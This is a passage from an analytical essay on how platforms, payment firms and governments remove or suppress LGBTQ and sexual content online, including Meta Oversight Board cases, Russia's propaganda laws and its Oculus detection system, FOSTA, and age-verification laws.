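The individual reviewers also had control, since either post would have stayed up that day if the last reviewer had agreed with the earlier ones. But Meta had designed a process in which a post could be reviewed again after being cleared. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly removing an innocent post, and that their mistakes are independent. Four reviews would then remove the post with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The Board warned that repeated reviews raise the risk of wrongful removal, and noted that hostile users can exploit this by reporting a post many times.

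### What the Board found and what Meta changed

The Oversight Board found that neither post broke any Meta rule. It also criticised the nudity rule, which banned "female nipples" with a long list of exceptions. Reviewers had to judge a person's sex from a photograph, then their gender identity, and sometimes whether a surgical scar was visible. Meta would allow a picture from a non-binary person and forbid the same picture from a cisgender woman. When in doubt, reviewers had to treat the body as female and apply the stricter rule.

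The solicitation rule affected health organisations too. The researcher Joanna Williams told the Board that nine of the twelve sexual health organisations she interviewed reported harm from Meta's moderation in this area. ACON, an Australian HIV organisation, said it now chose its words to avoid removal, even when other words would have reached its audience better.

The Board recommended that Meta carry out a full human rights assessment and then define clear criteria for nudity that do not discriminate by sex or gender. It also recommended that Meta explain publicly what counts as an offer of sex and as a suggestive pose, and narrow its reviewers' instructions to match the public rule. Some Board members wanted the nudity criteria to ignore sex and gender altogether, while others doubted that Meta could then protect women from people who share intimate pictures without consent.

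Meta had to restore the posts, but it did not have to follow the Board's recommendations. Meta replied that allowing all nudity would endanger privacy and dignity, and that women and non-binary people might suffer most. It carried out an internal review instead of the broad public assessment the Board wanted. In November 2023 Meta concluded that its nudity rule struck "an appropriate balance" and closed the matter. Its 2026 status list marks all three recommendations as partly implemented and complete.

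Meta's *Adult Sexual Solicitation and Sexually Explicit Language* policy no longer includes the test that combined contact details with a suggestive pose. It lets only adults see posts that link to adult subscription sites. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy still bans visible female nipples, with exceptions. Only adults may see nipples in the context of gender confirmation surgery, or bodies covered only by an opaque object.

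Under these public rules, the couple's posts would probably stay online, but teenagers might not see them. Meta does not publish its full instructions to reviewers, so outsiders cannot tell from the new wording alone whether the gap that caused the removals has closed.

### Rules written to suppress

Meta said it had removed the couple's content by mistake. In *Disorderly Content*, the law professor Waldman (2022) argues that the removal of queer content often results from moderation working as designed, though he does not claim that companies set out to target queer people. He compares it to the policing of American gay bars from the 1930s to the 1960s, when officers used vague laws against "lewdness" and "vagrancy". The couple's case partly supports his argument, because the reviewers' instructions made the removals likely.

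TikTok's leaked guidelines are more direct evidence, because some of them explicitly mentioned gay people. In September 2019 The Guardian reported on TikTok rules, used in places such as Turkey, that banned content showing gay couples holding hands or kissing and content supporting gay rights. These rules went further than local law required. TikTok said it no longer used them.

That December the German site Netzpolitik reported that TikTok had limited the reach of users it thought likely to be bullied. Moderators' list of these users included disabled people, fat people and people with a rainbow flag in their profile. TikTok said this had been a blunt, temporary response to bullying and that the approach was wrong. Waldman cites a September 2020 news report that TikTok had apologised for censoring "vulnerable" LGBT users.

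In March 2020 The Intercept published instructions to keep videos out of TikTok's main feed if they showed people with an "abnormal body shape" or a run-down home. The stated purpose was to attract and keep new users. TikTok again described the rules on appearance as an early attempt to prevent bullying, which fits poorly with that purpose. It also said most of the livestreaming rules in the leak were out of use or appeared never to have applied. The leaks show that the instructions existed, but not how often moderators followed them. More accurate software would only have suppressed the targeted videos more thoroughly.

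Tumblr's ban was public and applied to all users. From 17 December 2018, it prohibited most images of genitals, sex acts and "female-presenting nipples", while allowing written erotica, nude artworks and photographs of breastfeeding or surgery. The classifier also flagged permitted images, so what was removed depended on the software as well as the rule.

The New York City Commission on Human Rights investigated whether the ban discriminated against LGBTQ users. In a settlement announced in February 2022, Tumblr agreed to improve its appeals, train moderators on sexual orientation and gender identity, review old cases and hire an expert to check its algorithms for bias. The settlement left the ban in place. That November Tumblr, by then under a new owner, Automattic, chose to allow nudity again, but not images of explicit sex acts.

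### Meta's rule changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta changed its rules on hateful conduct to leave more speech online. Users could call gay or transgender people mentally ill. They could also argue for excluding people from certain jobs because of their gender or, on religious grounds, their sexual orientation. Meta cut automated enforcement at the same time.

Zuckerberg said the old restrictions on subjects like immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, objected that people could say things on television or in Congress that they could not say on Meta's platforms. There is a reasonable case for this view, because whether transgender women should compete in women's sport is a contested political question, and a company that deletes one side's arguments influences the debate. The Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight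 board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’* reports that Paolo Carozza, the Oversight Board's co-chair, likewise supported removing speech only where it is substantially connected to tangible harm.

Kaplan's argument is a weaker defence of the provision on mental illness, because Meta still forbade the same insult against most other protected groups. Another Board co-chair, Helle Thorning-Schmidt, told reporters she was "very concerned" about transgender people's rights on the platforms, because hate speech can lead to harm offline, according to PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025). GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, had argued in 2024 that deliberately calling a transgender person by the wrong gender is hate speech that Meta should curb. The Board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and without disclosing any prior human rights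 checks, InnovationAus reported.

In April 2025 the Board decided cases about two posts, one objecting to a transgender woman in a women's bathroom and the other to a transgender girl who had won a race. Users had reported both posts several times before the rules changed, and Meta had left them up. According to NZ Herald, the Board found that neither post broke the old or the new rules on hate speech, though a minority thought both had broken the old ones. The rule change therefore did not affect the outcome for these posts. It probably mattered more for posts that called transgender people ill, which the old rules had clearly prohibited.

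The Board asked Meta to assess the effects on LGBTQ people and to drop the word "transgenderism" from its policy. Meta was still "assessing feasibility" of both requests in June 2026. The loosening also did little for speech like the couple's, because Meta kept its ban on showing female nipples.

### Users who report posts

Users cannot delete each other's posts, but their reports affect which posts reviewers see. Waldman argues that reporting censors queer content because it subjects that content to other people's heterosexual norms. Someone offended by a picture of two men kissing can report it as sexual, while few people would report the same kiss between a man and a woman. Reviewers would then examine pictures of gay couples more often, even if they applied the rules consistently.

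The 2021 post supports part of this argument. Software had let it through, and a reviewer would probably not have removed it without the fourth user report. But the first three reports had failed, and the reports against the two posts about transgender people all failed. A report can put a post in front of a reviewer, but the company's rules and instructions largely determine what happens next. The company also decides whether repeated reports lead to repeated reviews, so it has considerable control over how far a hostile campaign can succeed.

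### Advertisers and app stores

Moscufo and Dobuski (2022), in *LGBTQ+ community facing increased social media bias, author says*, interviewed Alexander Monea, a professor at George Mason University, who blames an "over-policed" internet on the few companies that control it and depend on advertising. They also cite a 2019 report by the security company Cheq, which found that 73% of safe LGBTQ news articles were blocked from carrying advertisements. The figure shows that advertising systems can penalise LGBTQ subjects, but it covers news articles and does not measure how many social media posts platforms removed because of advertisers.

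Tumblr's ban shows how hard it is to separate such pressures. Apple dropped Tumblr's app in November 2018 over child sexual abuse material, and the ban followed within weeks. But a former Tumblr engineer told Vox that the company had been preparing the ban for about six months because Verizon, then its owner, could not sell advertisements next to pornography. If this account is right, Verizon's commercial aims led to the ban, and Apple's decision only brought the date forward.

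App stores continued to limit what Tumblr could do. Matt Mullenweg, Automattic's chief executive, wrote in 2022 that Tumblr could not practically return to its old openness, partly because Apple and the credit card companies opposed pornography. An app store can apply this pressure without examining any posts, and a government can apply it too by ordering the store to drop an app.

### Payment firms

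The removal of games from Steam and Itch.io in July 2025 shows how several companies can play a part in deciding what is removed. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, had called on payment firms to stop serving shops that sold games about rape and incest. Steam, a large PC game shop owned by Valve, then banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. It also removed many adult games, a large share of which had incest themes.

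Itch.io, a smaller shop popular with independent and LGBTQ developers, went further and hid everything marked as adult from search and browsing while it checked what its payment firms would accept. This affected games that had nothing to do with rape or incest, including work about queer relationships. Many pages were still available to anyone with the link, so much of the damage was that fewer people found the games. Itch.io later restored free adult games to search but kept paid ones hidden while it looked for a payment firm that would support them.

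Itch.io decided to hide the games, and a different decision would have kept them visible. But it said it had to act because losing its payment firms would have threatened the whole shop, including the developers of games for children. The counterfactual test therefore has to account for the consequences of each alternative. If its payment firms had allowed it time, Itch.io could realistically have chosen a narrower filter or given more notice, but it could hardly have ignored the firms.

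The payment firms disagreed with Valve about who had made the demand. Mastercard stated in August 2025 that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and had dealt with the payment processors and their banks instead. Valve said the processors had rejected its policy of selling any legal game, citing a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the Mastercard brand. Both accounts can be true, because Mastercard could control the outcome without judging any game itself as long as the processors expected it to enforce the rule, which they did.

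## How governments order removals directly

Governments can go further than payment firms because they can order removals by law. Their control is direct when a public authority specifies what to remove and a platform or network is legally required to comply. The order may cover one post, a whole subject or an entire app.

Governments have four main means of doing this, which differ mostly in who has to find the speech.

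| Means | What the authority names | Who finds the speech | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law banning a subject | A topic, such as same-sex relationships | Publishers and platforms | Russia's "propaganda" laws |
| An order about one item | A post, article or song | Officials, often after a complaint | An Australian notice to X |
| An order to remove an app or block a site | A whole service | Officials | China's order to Apple about two dating apps |
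| Detection software run by the state | Nothing by itself, but it flags material for officials | The software | Russia's Oculus system |

Automation can let officials or platforms enforce a ban on the same posts with less labour. It can also widen the ban by removing posts that would otherwise have stayed up. Both can happen at once, because a regulator that can check a thousand times as many pictures will find some that its staff would never have seen.

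### Russia's bans and fines

Russia has used all four means. In 2013 it banned "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" among minors. In December 2022 it extended the ban to audiences of all ages, raised the maximum fine for organisations to 5 million rubles and made it easier for Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, to block websites without going to court. *Surveillance of journalists with spyware or other technologies*, a page of alerts from the International Press Institute, describes "propaganda" as "promoting" homosexuality in a positive or neutral context, so little except hostile speech is clearly safe.

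In November 2023 Russia's Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist after a closed hearing. No organisation of that name existed to contest the case. After the ruling, people risked prison for taking part in the supposed movement and fines or short detention for displaying its symbols. Anyone searching the internet for violations could now simply look for the rainbow flag.

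Courts continue to fine companies under these laws. In October 2026 the Moscow City Court upheld a 4-million-ruble fine against the American games company Roblox, according to Vedomosti's *Мосгорсуд оставил в силе штраф Roblox за пропаганду запрещенного ЛГБТ* (2026). Roskomnadzor had already blocked Roblox in Russia the previous December. In November a Moscow court fined the music service FreshTunes over two songs, according to Moskva 24's *В Москве оштрафовали сервис FreshTunes за публикацию песен с пропагандой ЛГБТ* (2026).

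A fine does not always get the material removed. A Moscow court fined the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, 15.2 million rubles for leaving content online, including articles flagged as "LGBT propaganda" (Ziegler, 2026, *Moscow Court Fines Wikimedia Foundation 15.2 Million Rubles*). An earlier entry on the same law blog, *Russia penalises Wikipedia* (Ziegler, 2026), probably describes the same fine in euros and lists alleged military secrets among the grounds, so only part of the sum concerns sexuality. An American foundation can leave the articles up if it accepts the risk of being blocked in Russia, but a company that wants to keep its Russian users has less freedom to do so.

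The TikTok case is the most relevant to automation. Since February 2021, Russian law has required large social networks to look for prohibited material themselves, a duty the Russian press calls "self-control". On 30 June 2026, a Moscow court fined TikTok for refusing to monitor LGBT content, according to *TikTok оштрафовали на 3,5 миллиона рублей за нарушение закона России* (2026), a report by the state news agency RIA Novosti. The report gives the fine as 3.5 million rubles in one place and 3 million in another. Life.ru's *TikTok получил в РФ новый штраф за пропаганду ЛГБТ* (2026) gives the fine as 3 million rubles and the offence as refusing to delete material.

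These are different offences. A platform can delete a video by hand once an official points it out, but nobody could monitor everything on TikTok that way. If RIA Novosti's description is right, Russia is in effect requiring TikTok to automate moderation of a subject at its own expense. EU law forbids governments from imposing a general duty of this kind.

### Oculus

Oculus is an image-recognition system run by the Main Radio Frequency Centre, a body under Roskomnadzor. The centre put out a tender for it worth 57.7 million rubles, about $783,000, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities announce launch of Oculus* (2023). Testing began in December 2022. In January 2023 the centre connected Oculus to Roskomnadzor's other monitoring tools, and on 13 February it announced that the system was fully working.

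The centre says Oculus searches the internet for photographs and videos and uses a neural network to detect particular symbols, scenes and actions in them. It also reads any text in the images, such as meme captions. It flags material in categories that include extremism, calls to join illegal protests, suicide, drugs and "LGBT propaganda". Investigative journalists had reported days earlier that it could find "positive depictions" of LGBTQ culture and memes mocking President Putin, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Launches Web Crawler for Anti-Putin Memes, Banned Content* (2023).

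Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's media watchdog launches search system of banned content Oculus* (2023) reports an official target of checking over 200,000 images a day, at about three seconds each. People had been checking 106 images and 101 videos a day, so the target would be a nearly thousandfold increase in items checked. At three seconds an image, a single process could check only 28,800 a day, so the target requires at least seven processes running at once, which is easily achievable.

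These figures do not measure accuracy, however, and they all come from the centre or the developers. Meduza's *Roskomnadzor sets aside 58 million rubles for system to find banned content* (2022) reports that an unnamed source familiar with the project doubted that anyone could build the system as planned. The schedule at the time allowed four months. Oculus launched only two months late, but the developers were to go on improving it until 2025, and recognising banned material across several shots of a video was still only planned, so the source may have been right about the full system. The official claims do not establish how often Oculus is wrong, who checks its flags or how many removals have followed from them.

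The checking matters because even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose Oculus examines 200,000 images a day and wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff would face 2,000 false alarms a day, about ten times as many items as they used to examine in total. Checking them all would require many more people. Otherwise, staff would have to ignore most of the flags or act on them without looking closely.

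The law's breadth partly hides this weakness. A classifier can learn to recognise a rainbow flag much more easily than it can learn to tell whether a photograph celebrates the flag, reports on a march or mocks the people carrying it. Confusing these would produce many false positives under a narrow law, but when the law covers both positive and neutral depictions, only removing the mocking photograph is clearly a mistake.

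The 2022 law and the 2023 ruling, not Oculus, changed what Russians may lawfully publish. If Oculus works as the centre claims, it greatly widens enforcement, because at 207 items a day officials would never have seen most pictures. Without a count of removals, it is impossible to say how much enforcement has widened.

A second system, Vepr, was intended to predict how information would spread and pass its findings to the authorities. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Roskomnadzor plans to use AI to monitor manipulations and social polarisation online* (2023) describes a list of about 100 topics for Vepr to track, with "LGBT propaganda" under the heading of destabilising Russian society. According to The Independent, the centre publicly described Oculus as a response to "provocations" and false reports about the war in Ukraine, which also had little to do with children.

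### Closed accounts and missing apps in China

In July 2021 WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, closed dozens of public accounts run by LGBT student groups. Readers who opened them found a notice that the account had broken the rules for public accounts. The closures came close together and affected groups at many universities, which suggests coordination, but no published order explains them. Officials may have told Tencent, WeChat's owner, to close the accounts, or the company may have acted on complaints or out of caution. The case is therefore not proof of direct government control.

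In November 2025, Apple removed the gay dating apps Blued and Finka from its Chinese app store. Apple told reporters that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had ordered the removal. The order mainly affected new users, since people who had already installed the apps could reportedly keep using them.

One order to one company was enough for every iPhone in the country, and no classifier had to judge a profile or a message. The removal of Blued and Finka shows that a government can suppress a great deal of speech with little effort and without AI if most people get their apps from a few stores. The method is also indiscriminate, affecting conversations about health or loneliness as much as any content the regulator might object to.

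### Hungary and Kazakhstan

On 15 June 2021, Hungary's parliament passed a law restricting minors' access to content that portrayed or promoted homosexuality, gender reassignment or a gender identity different from the sex assigned at birth. The law covered broadcasting and advertising, among other fields. The European Commission opened a case against it a month later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

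Automation seems to have played little part in enforcing the Hungarian law. In the best-known case, the Budapest authorities fined the bookshop chain Líra in 2023 for selling the graphic novel *Heartstopper* to young readers without sealed wrapping, a violation an inspector can find by visiting a shop. Software could still have applied the law's wording fairly well, because the law restricted works for what they depicted, whether or not the depiction was explicit.

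Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed a similar law at the end of 2025. It bans "propaganda" of "non-traditional sexual orientation" in the media and on online platforms, with fines and up to ten days' detention for repeat offenders. Because the law names online platforms, it could lead to automated filtering if the authorities demand that platforms search for such material. The law is too recent for there to be good evidence on whether they will.

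### The protection of children

Governments usually defend such laws as protecting children. Kazakhstan's education minister argued that what children see online can harm their ideas about family and morality. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's outgoing prime minister, wrote that his government had "protected Hungarian children from aggressive LGBTQ propaganda", quoted in JURIST's *Rights organization calls on Hungary to repeal anti-LGBTQ law*. This reasoning predates the internet. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) cites British laws against "materials promoting homosexuality", which dated from the late 1980s and remained partly in force until 2003.

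Russia's Constitutional Court accepted the argument in 2014 and upheld the ban on propaganda among minors. The European Court of Human Rights rejected it in 2017 in *Bayev and Others v. Russia*, a case brought by three activists whom Russian courts had fined for displaying placards. The European judges found that the government had neither explained how a message could turn a child gay nor produced scientific evidence that it could. Russia has since left the court's jurisdiction. Extending the ban to adult audiences in 2022 weakened Russia's defence, because protecting children cannot by itself justify restricting speech between adults.

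The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the Hungarian law on 21 April 2026. As summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Values of the European Union* (2026), its reasoning on child protection runs as follows:

1. A state may restrict media services to protect children, or to respect parents' right to educate them according to their convictions.
2. Where no common EU rules exist, the state has some freedom to decide what material is likely to harm minors.
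3. It must use that freedom without discriminating by sex or sexual orientation.
4. Hungary's law assumed that any portrayal of homosexuality or gender reassignment harms children, whatever it contains.
5. That assumption prefers some identities to others and stigmatises the rest, so child protection cannot justify it.

The fourth step matters most. Unlike a rule against explicit sex in children's films, which applies to every couple, a rule against portraying homosexuality would let a cartoon show a man kissing a woman but forbid an equally explicit kiss between two men. The Court held that states can protect children from unsuitable programmes without drawing that distinction. It also criticised the law's title, which associated LGBT people with convicted paedophiles. For the first time in a case against a member state, it found a separate breach of Article 2 of the EU Treaty, which lists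 the Union's founding values.

The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, objects that the ruling lets EU institutions override national family policy whenever they call it discriminatory. The objection raises a real question about who should decide, since Hungarian voters had repeatedly re-elected the government that passed the law. But it overstates how much power the Court took from Hungary, which may still set age limits for sexual content and decide which material is too mature for children, as long as it does not judge the material by the identity of the people in it.

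Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 on 13 October 2026 to remove the ban on portrayal and promotion, after Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in the April election. The new text protects minors from content that could "seriously impair" their development, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). Szilvia Gyurkó, a state secretary, said the aim was to stop linking child protection to sexual orientation or gender identity, as quoted in Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026). Orbán's party, Fidesz, accused the government of "neutering" the law under EU pressure.

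That accusation had some force because EU governments ended a procedure restricting Hungary's access to EU funds and programmes on the day of the vote, according to Federalna's *Mađarski parlament usvojio izmjene zakona o zaštiti djece* (2026). The article also reports a warning from Human Rights Watch that other discriminatory provisions remain, including those used to ban Pride marches. The new standard is also vague, and a hostile regulator could try to bring back part of the old ban through its interpretation of "serious impairment".

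### An Australian order against the opposite viewpoint

The Administrative Review Tribunal's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2025) describes how Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its powers to protect a transgender man from a critic.

On 28 February 2024 Chris Elston, a Canadian activist, posted a link on X to a Daily Mail article about Teddy Cook, a member of a World Health Organization committee on transgender health. Elston called Cook a woman and wrote that people who belong in psychiatric wards were writing guidelines for other such people. X's software, without Elston's input, added three pictures from the article, including one of a man having sex with a dog.

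Cook complained to the Commissioner, whose staff first sent X an informal request to review the post. X replied that the post broke none of its rules and left it up. On 22 March the Commissioner issued a formal removal notice, and X blocked the post in Australia. X had not changed its own judgment of the post, so its different response shows the effect of the notice's legal force.

Australian law allows such a notice only if an ordinary reasonable person would conclude that the author probably intended to cause serious harm to a particular Australian adult, and a reasonable person in the target's position would find the material menacing, harassing or offensive. Serious harm can include serious distress, but not ordinary upset or anger. The Commissioner's office inferred intent from the wording and from the size of Elston's following, about 395,000 people.

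X and Elston both challenged the notice, and the tribunal set it aside on 1 July 2025. Deputy President O'Donovan agreed that Cook could reasonably find the post offensive, and accepted that on its own it looked like an attempt to wound him. But Elston had not heard of Cook before reading the article, described all transgender people by their birth sex, and had taken no steps to bring the post to Cook's attention. O'Donovan thought Elston was indifferent to Cook's distress, which was not enough to show an intention to cause it.

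The tribunal reasoned that without the intention requirement, the law would become a broad censorship tool based on people's emotional reactions. Someone in Cook's position might object that the distress is the same whether the author intended it or merely did not care, but the requirement protects speakers on both sides. Without it, a regulator hostile to transgender people could use the same power against a post that religious conservatives found distressing.

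The order also achieved little for Cook. Elston posted about him another 31 times after the block. The original post had about 377,000 views when the Commissioner acted, and Elston's posts about Cook reached 6.7 million views in total.

Software played no part in detecting the post or deciding on the order, so automation neither widened the ban nor made it easier to enforce. Either would be difficult under this law because the legal test concerns the author's intention. Timothy Graham, an expert witness on how X works, told the tribunal that nobody could determine that intention from the post or from other data on the platform. A classifier that uses only such data could flag insults for a person to examine, but it could not apply the legal test. Russia's ban is much easier to automate because it requires no finding about what the author meant to do to anyone.

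### Measuring blocked websites

Outsiders can measure blocked websites more easily than deleted posts. In *No Access* (2021), Bishop, Filastò and colleagues studied the blocking of LGBTIQ sites in Indonesia, Malaysia, Iran, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, the rights group OutRight and the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) ran the study jointly. OONI publishes free software for detecting censorship, which volunteers run on their own connections. The software tries to open websites from a list and records what happens. The researchers combined these measurements with interviews about how blocking affected people.

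The researchers counted a site as blocked when an internet provider returned a "block page", a notice that access is restricted. Providers in all six countries showed such notices. Saudi Arabia blocked most consistently, and most of the LGBTIQ addresses found blocked there failed in more than 75% of tests. This percentage does not measure the share of people who were blocked. A site could fail in only 80 of 100 tests because some providers did not block it, or because the block began partway through the study.

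OONI's *No Access* summary says the researchers chose these countries because they were already known to censor LGBTIQ content and use block pages, so the results cannot show how common such blocking is worldwide. The method suits China poorly because Chinese filters usually break the connection without displaying a notice. The study also predates Russia's 2022 law. Testing whether Instagram opens cannot detect a single missing post. Tomasev and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had yet done a large-scale study of censored queer content, which would also have to cover censorship within platforms.

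Website blocking is also automated, but it works much more simply than Oculus. A provider's equipment compares each requested address with a list and blocks any match. This takes very little computing power, and it can block more than the government ordered without any classifier making a mistake. On an encrypted site, the provider can usually see which site a person is visiting but not which page, so it cannot easily block a single article. In August 2015, Roskomnadzor told Russian providers to block one Wikipedia article about a cannabis product, and some briefly blocked the whole encyclopedia. An order against one article on sexuality could have the same effect.

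## How governments cause removals indirectly

A government can change what platforms remove without ordering any removal. It can make platforms liable for what their users post, or its officials can press a company informally. In both cases the company chooses which posts to remove, and it may remove many that are lawful.

Collateral censorship is the removal of lawful speech by an intermediary that fears liability for what others say. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, explains why this differs from ordinary caution. A sex worker who posts a warning about a violent client knows whether it is true and benefits from posting it, for example by feeling that it has protected others. The platform knows neither the client nor the facts and loses almost no advertising income by removing the warning, so it will remove a post that its author would have defended.

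### A model of the platform's choice

Let p be the chance that a post is unlawful, L the platform's cost if it leaves unlawful speech up, and V its cost if it removes lawful speech. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × L, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × V. A platform that only wants to keep its costs down removes the post when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × V, which is the same as

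p > V / (L + V).

| V | L | The platform removes a post if its chance of being unlawful exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 99 | about 9% |

Suppose a platform removes any post with more than a 1% chance of being unlawful. If 1,000 posts each have a 2% chance, the platform removes all of them, although about 980 are lawful.

Liability laws raise L, while V usually stays low, partly because users rarely challenge removals. When Jonathon Penney surveyed 1,296 people about hypothetical copyright takedowns, only 34% said they would challenge a takedown they thought was wrong.

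Grimmelmann and Zhang (2023), in *An Economic Model of Online Intermediary Liability*, add the public's interest and the option of checking a post before acting. To illustrate their equations with invented figures, suppose a post earns the platform 1 unit and benefits society by 10, a harmful post does 100 units of damage, and the law makes the platform pay for all of it. Without checking, society would benefit from keeping the post up as long as its chance of being harmful was below 10%, but the platform would remove it above 1%.

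Suppose a reviewer can determine whether a post is harmful at a cost of 2 units. The best outcome for society would be for the platform to leave up posts with a risk below about 2%, check those between 2% and 80%, and remove the rest. But the platform will not spend 2 units to save a post that earns it 1, so it still removes every post above 1% without review. Grimmelmann and Zhang attribute this over-removal to the platform's difficulty in telling which posts are harmful and to its receiving only part of their value. They also find that freeing platforms from liability does not guarantee a better result, because a platform may then keep harmful posts that make money and remove valuable ones that do not.

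The simple formula leaves out several things. A platform that removes too much may lose users and its reputation, which raises V, though Wu doubts that this is enough, since users often have nowhere comparable to go and cannot see what a platform removed. Legal duties to protect speech or explain removals also raise V. Advertisers who dislike sexual content can push V below zero, giving the company a reason to remove lawful posts even if L is zero. L itself depends on how likely the company thinks a penalty is, and a frightened company may misjudge this. A platform can also take steps other than removing a post, such as checking users' ages or closing a whole service.

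The prediction that platforms facing legal risk would err towards removal has held up fairly well. Keller reports in *Internet Platforms* that they have routinely done so over two decades of experience with laws that create this risk.

### FOSTA

The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA, became US law on 11 April 2018. It was meant to stop websites from helping traffickers, who sell sex with children or with adults subjected to force, fraud or coercion. The law removed part of platforms' protection from lawsuits and state prosecutions. It also created a federal crime of running an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to 25 years in prison in the most serious cases.

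The crime covers consensual sex work as well as trafficking, and the two are hard to tell apart online. Justice Department officials told Congress's audit office, the GAO, that advertisements for commercial sex rarely, if ever, indicate trafficking (*Sex Trafficking*, 2021). A platform therefore has little evidence for estimating p, and L includes prison.

Companies reacted at once. Olanrewaju (2025), in *The Impact of a Bad [Flawed] Internet Law*, a report for the campaign group Fight for the Future, writes that after Congress passed the bill, Craigslist closed its personal ads, Reddit began deleting content pre-emptively and Google removed adult material from people's Drive accounts. Craigslist said that keeping the ads would endanger its other services. The closure, which involved no classifier, also ended ordinary dating ads, including those of gay men and lesbians.

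There is little evidence that FOSTA reduced trafficking. GAO found that by March 2021 prosecutors had brought one case under the criminal provision FOSTA created, and no victim had won damages under that provision. The Justice Department said the law was new and that older statutes worked well. Federal authorities had seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex, five days before FOSTA took effect. After the seizure and the new law, many site operators moved abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence. A law can deter without prosecutions, so the low number of cases does not prove that FOSTA failed.

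The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020). Hacking//Hustling, a group led by sex workers, surveyed 98 people online, and a partner organisation surveyed 38 people who mainly worked on the street. Of the online group, 72.5% reported more economic instability since April 2018 and 81% had difficulty advertising. Many had relied on "bad-date lists", where sex workers warn each other about violent clients, and at least one screening service, VerifyHim, closed after the law passed. The street-based workers, most of whom had no bank account, did not feel the same immediate effects.

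The survey cannot separate the effects of FOSTA from those of losing Backpage, so Blunt and Wolf worded their questions as "before/after April 2018". Respondents were volunteers from sex workers' networks, and there was no comparison group. Their answers are good evidence that many online workers lost income and safety tools that spring, but much weaker evidence for the article's conclusion that the changes made people more vulnerable to trafficking.

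Other studies support this. Goldman (2020) reports in *New Paper Explains How FOSTA Devastated Male Sex Workers* that very few participants in a study of male sex workers had felt unsafe with clients they met online, because they could screen them first. The *SAFE SEX Workers Study Act* summary from Senator Warren's office cites a 2022 survey in which almost 40% of sex workers reported more physical and sexual assault after the law, but adds that there had been no national investigation.

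Three-quarters of Blunt and Wolf's online respondents were LGBTQIA, so the article measures harm to the LGBTQ people among them. Because it does not compare LGBTQ respondents with the others, it does not establish that FOSTA harmed them more.

The effect on sexual health information is less clear. Facebook widened its sexual solicitation rule six months after FOSTA but gave a different reason for the change. Sexual health organisations later reported losing posts under Meta's rules. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld FOSTA but read it narrowly, as covering people who aid or abet prostitution. That reading should protect health advice and political advocacy in court, but it came five years after the companies had made their decisions.

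### Age verification

Age-verification laws aim to keep children away from pornography. A 2023 Texas law requires commercial websites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and "harmful to minors". Sites that don't comply face penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if a child gains access.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that states may keep such material from children and that the law burdened adults only incidentally, so it did not have to pass the strictest constitutional test. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, accepted the aim but thought Texas should have to show that it could not protect children with less interference in what adults may lawfully read and view.

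The laws change behaviour, though perhaps not in the way legislators want. Lang and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches in American states with and without such laws. In states with the laws, searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%, searches for the largest non-compliant site rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The figures do not separate children from adults. Pornhub blocked visitors from Texas in 2024, so adults there lost access to lawful material on the site.

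The link to LGBTQ content is mostly a prediction. EFF thinks an Oklahoma law, in force since November 2024, could apply to the websites of GLAAD or Planned Parenthood because it borrows an older definition of "sexual conduct" that includes acts of "homosexuality". The wording is discriminatory, and it resembles that of a New York statute the Supreme Court upheld in 1968. But laws of this type normally also require that the material appeal to a sexual interest and lack serious value for minors, and a GLAAD page would not meet those conditions. A cautious website might still block more than the law requires, but EFF does not say how many have.

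### Duties to protect children on social media

The Kids Online Safety Act, a proposed US law, would cover more than pornography sites. It would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design does not expose minors to harms such as eating disorders, drug use and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it, and the sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

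EFF predicts that under the Kids Online Safety Act, platforms would delete posts about sex education and LGBTQ identity to avoid investigations. It quotes a sponsor of the bill, Senator Marsha Blackburn, who spoke of protecting children from "the transgender" in American culture. Supporters reply that the bill regulates design features such as autoplay and recommendations. In early 2024 the sponsors took enforcement of the bill's central duty away from state attorneys general, and several LGBTQ organisations, including GLAAD, then dropped their opposition. The change removed the most obvious route to politically motivated cases, but federal regulators can be political too. Because the bill has not been in force, neither its benefits nor any over-removal can be measured.

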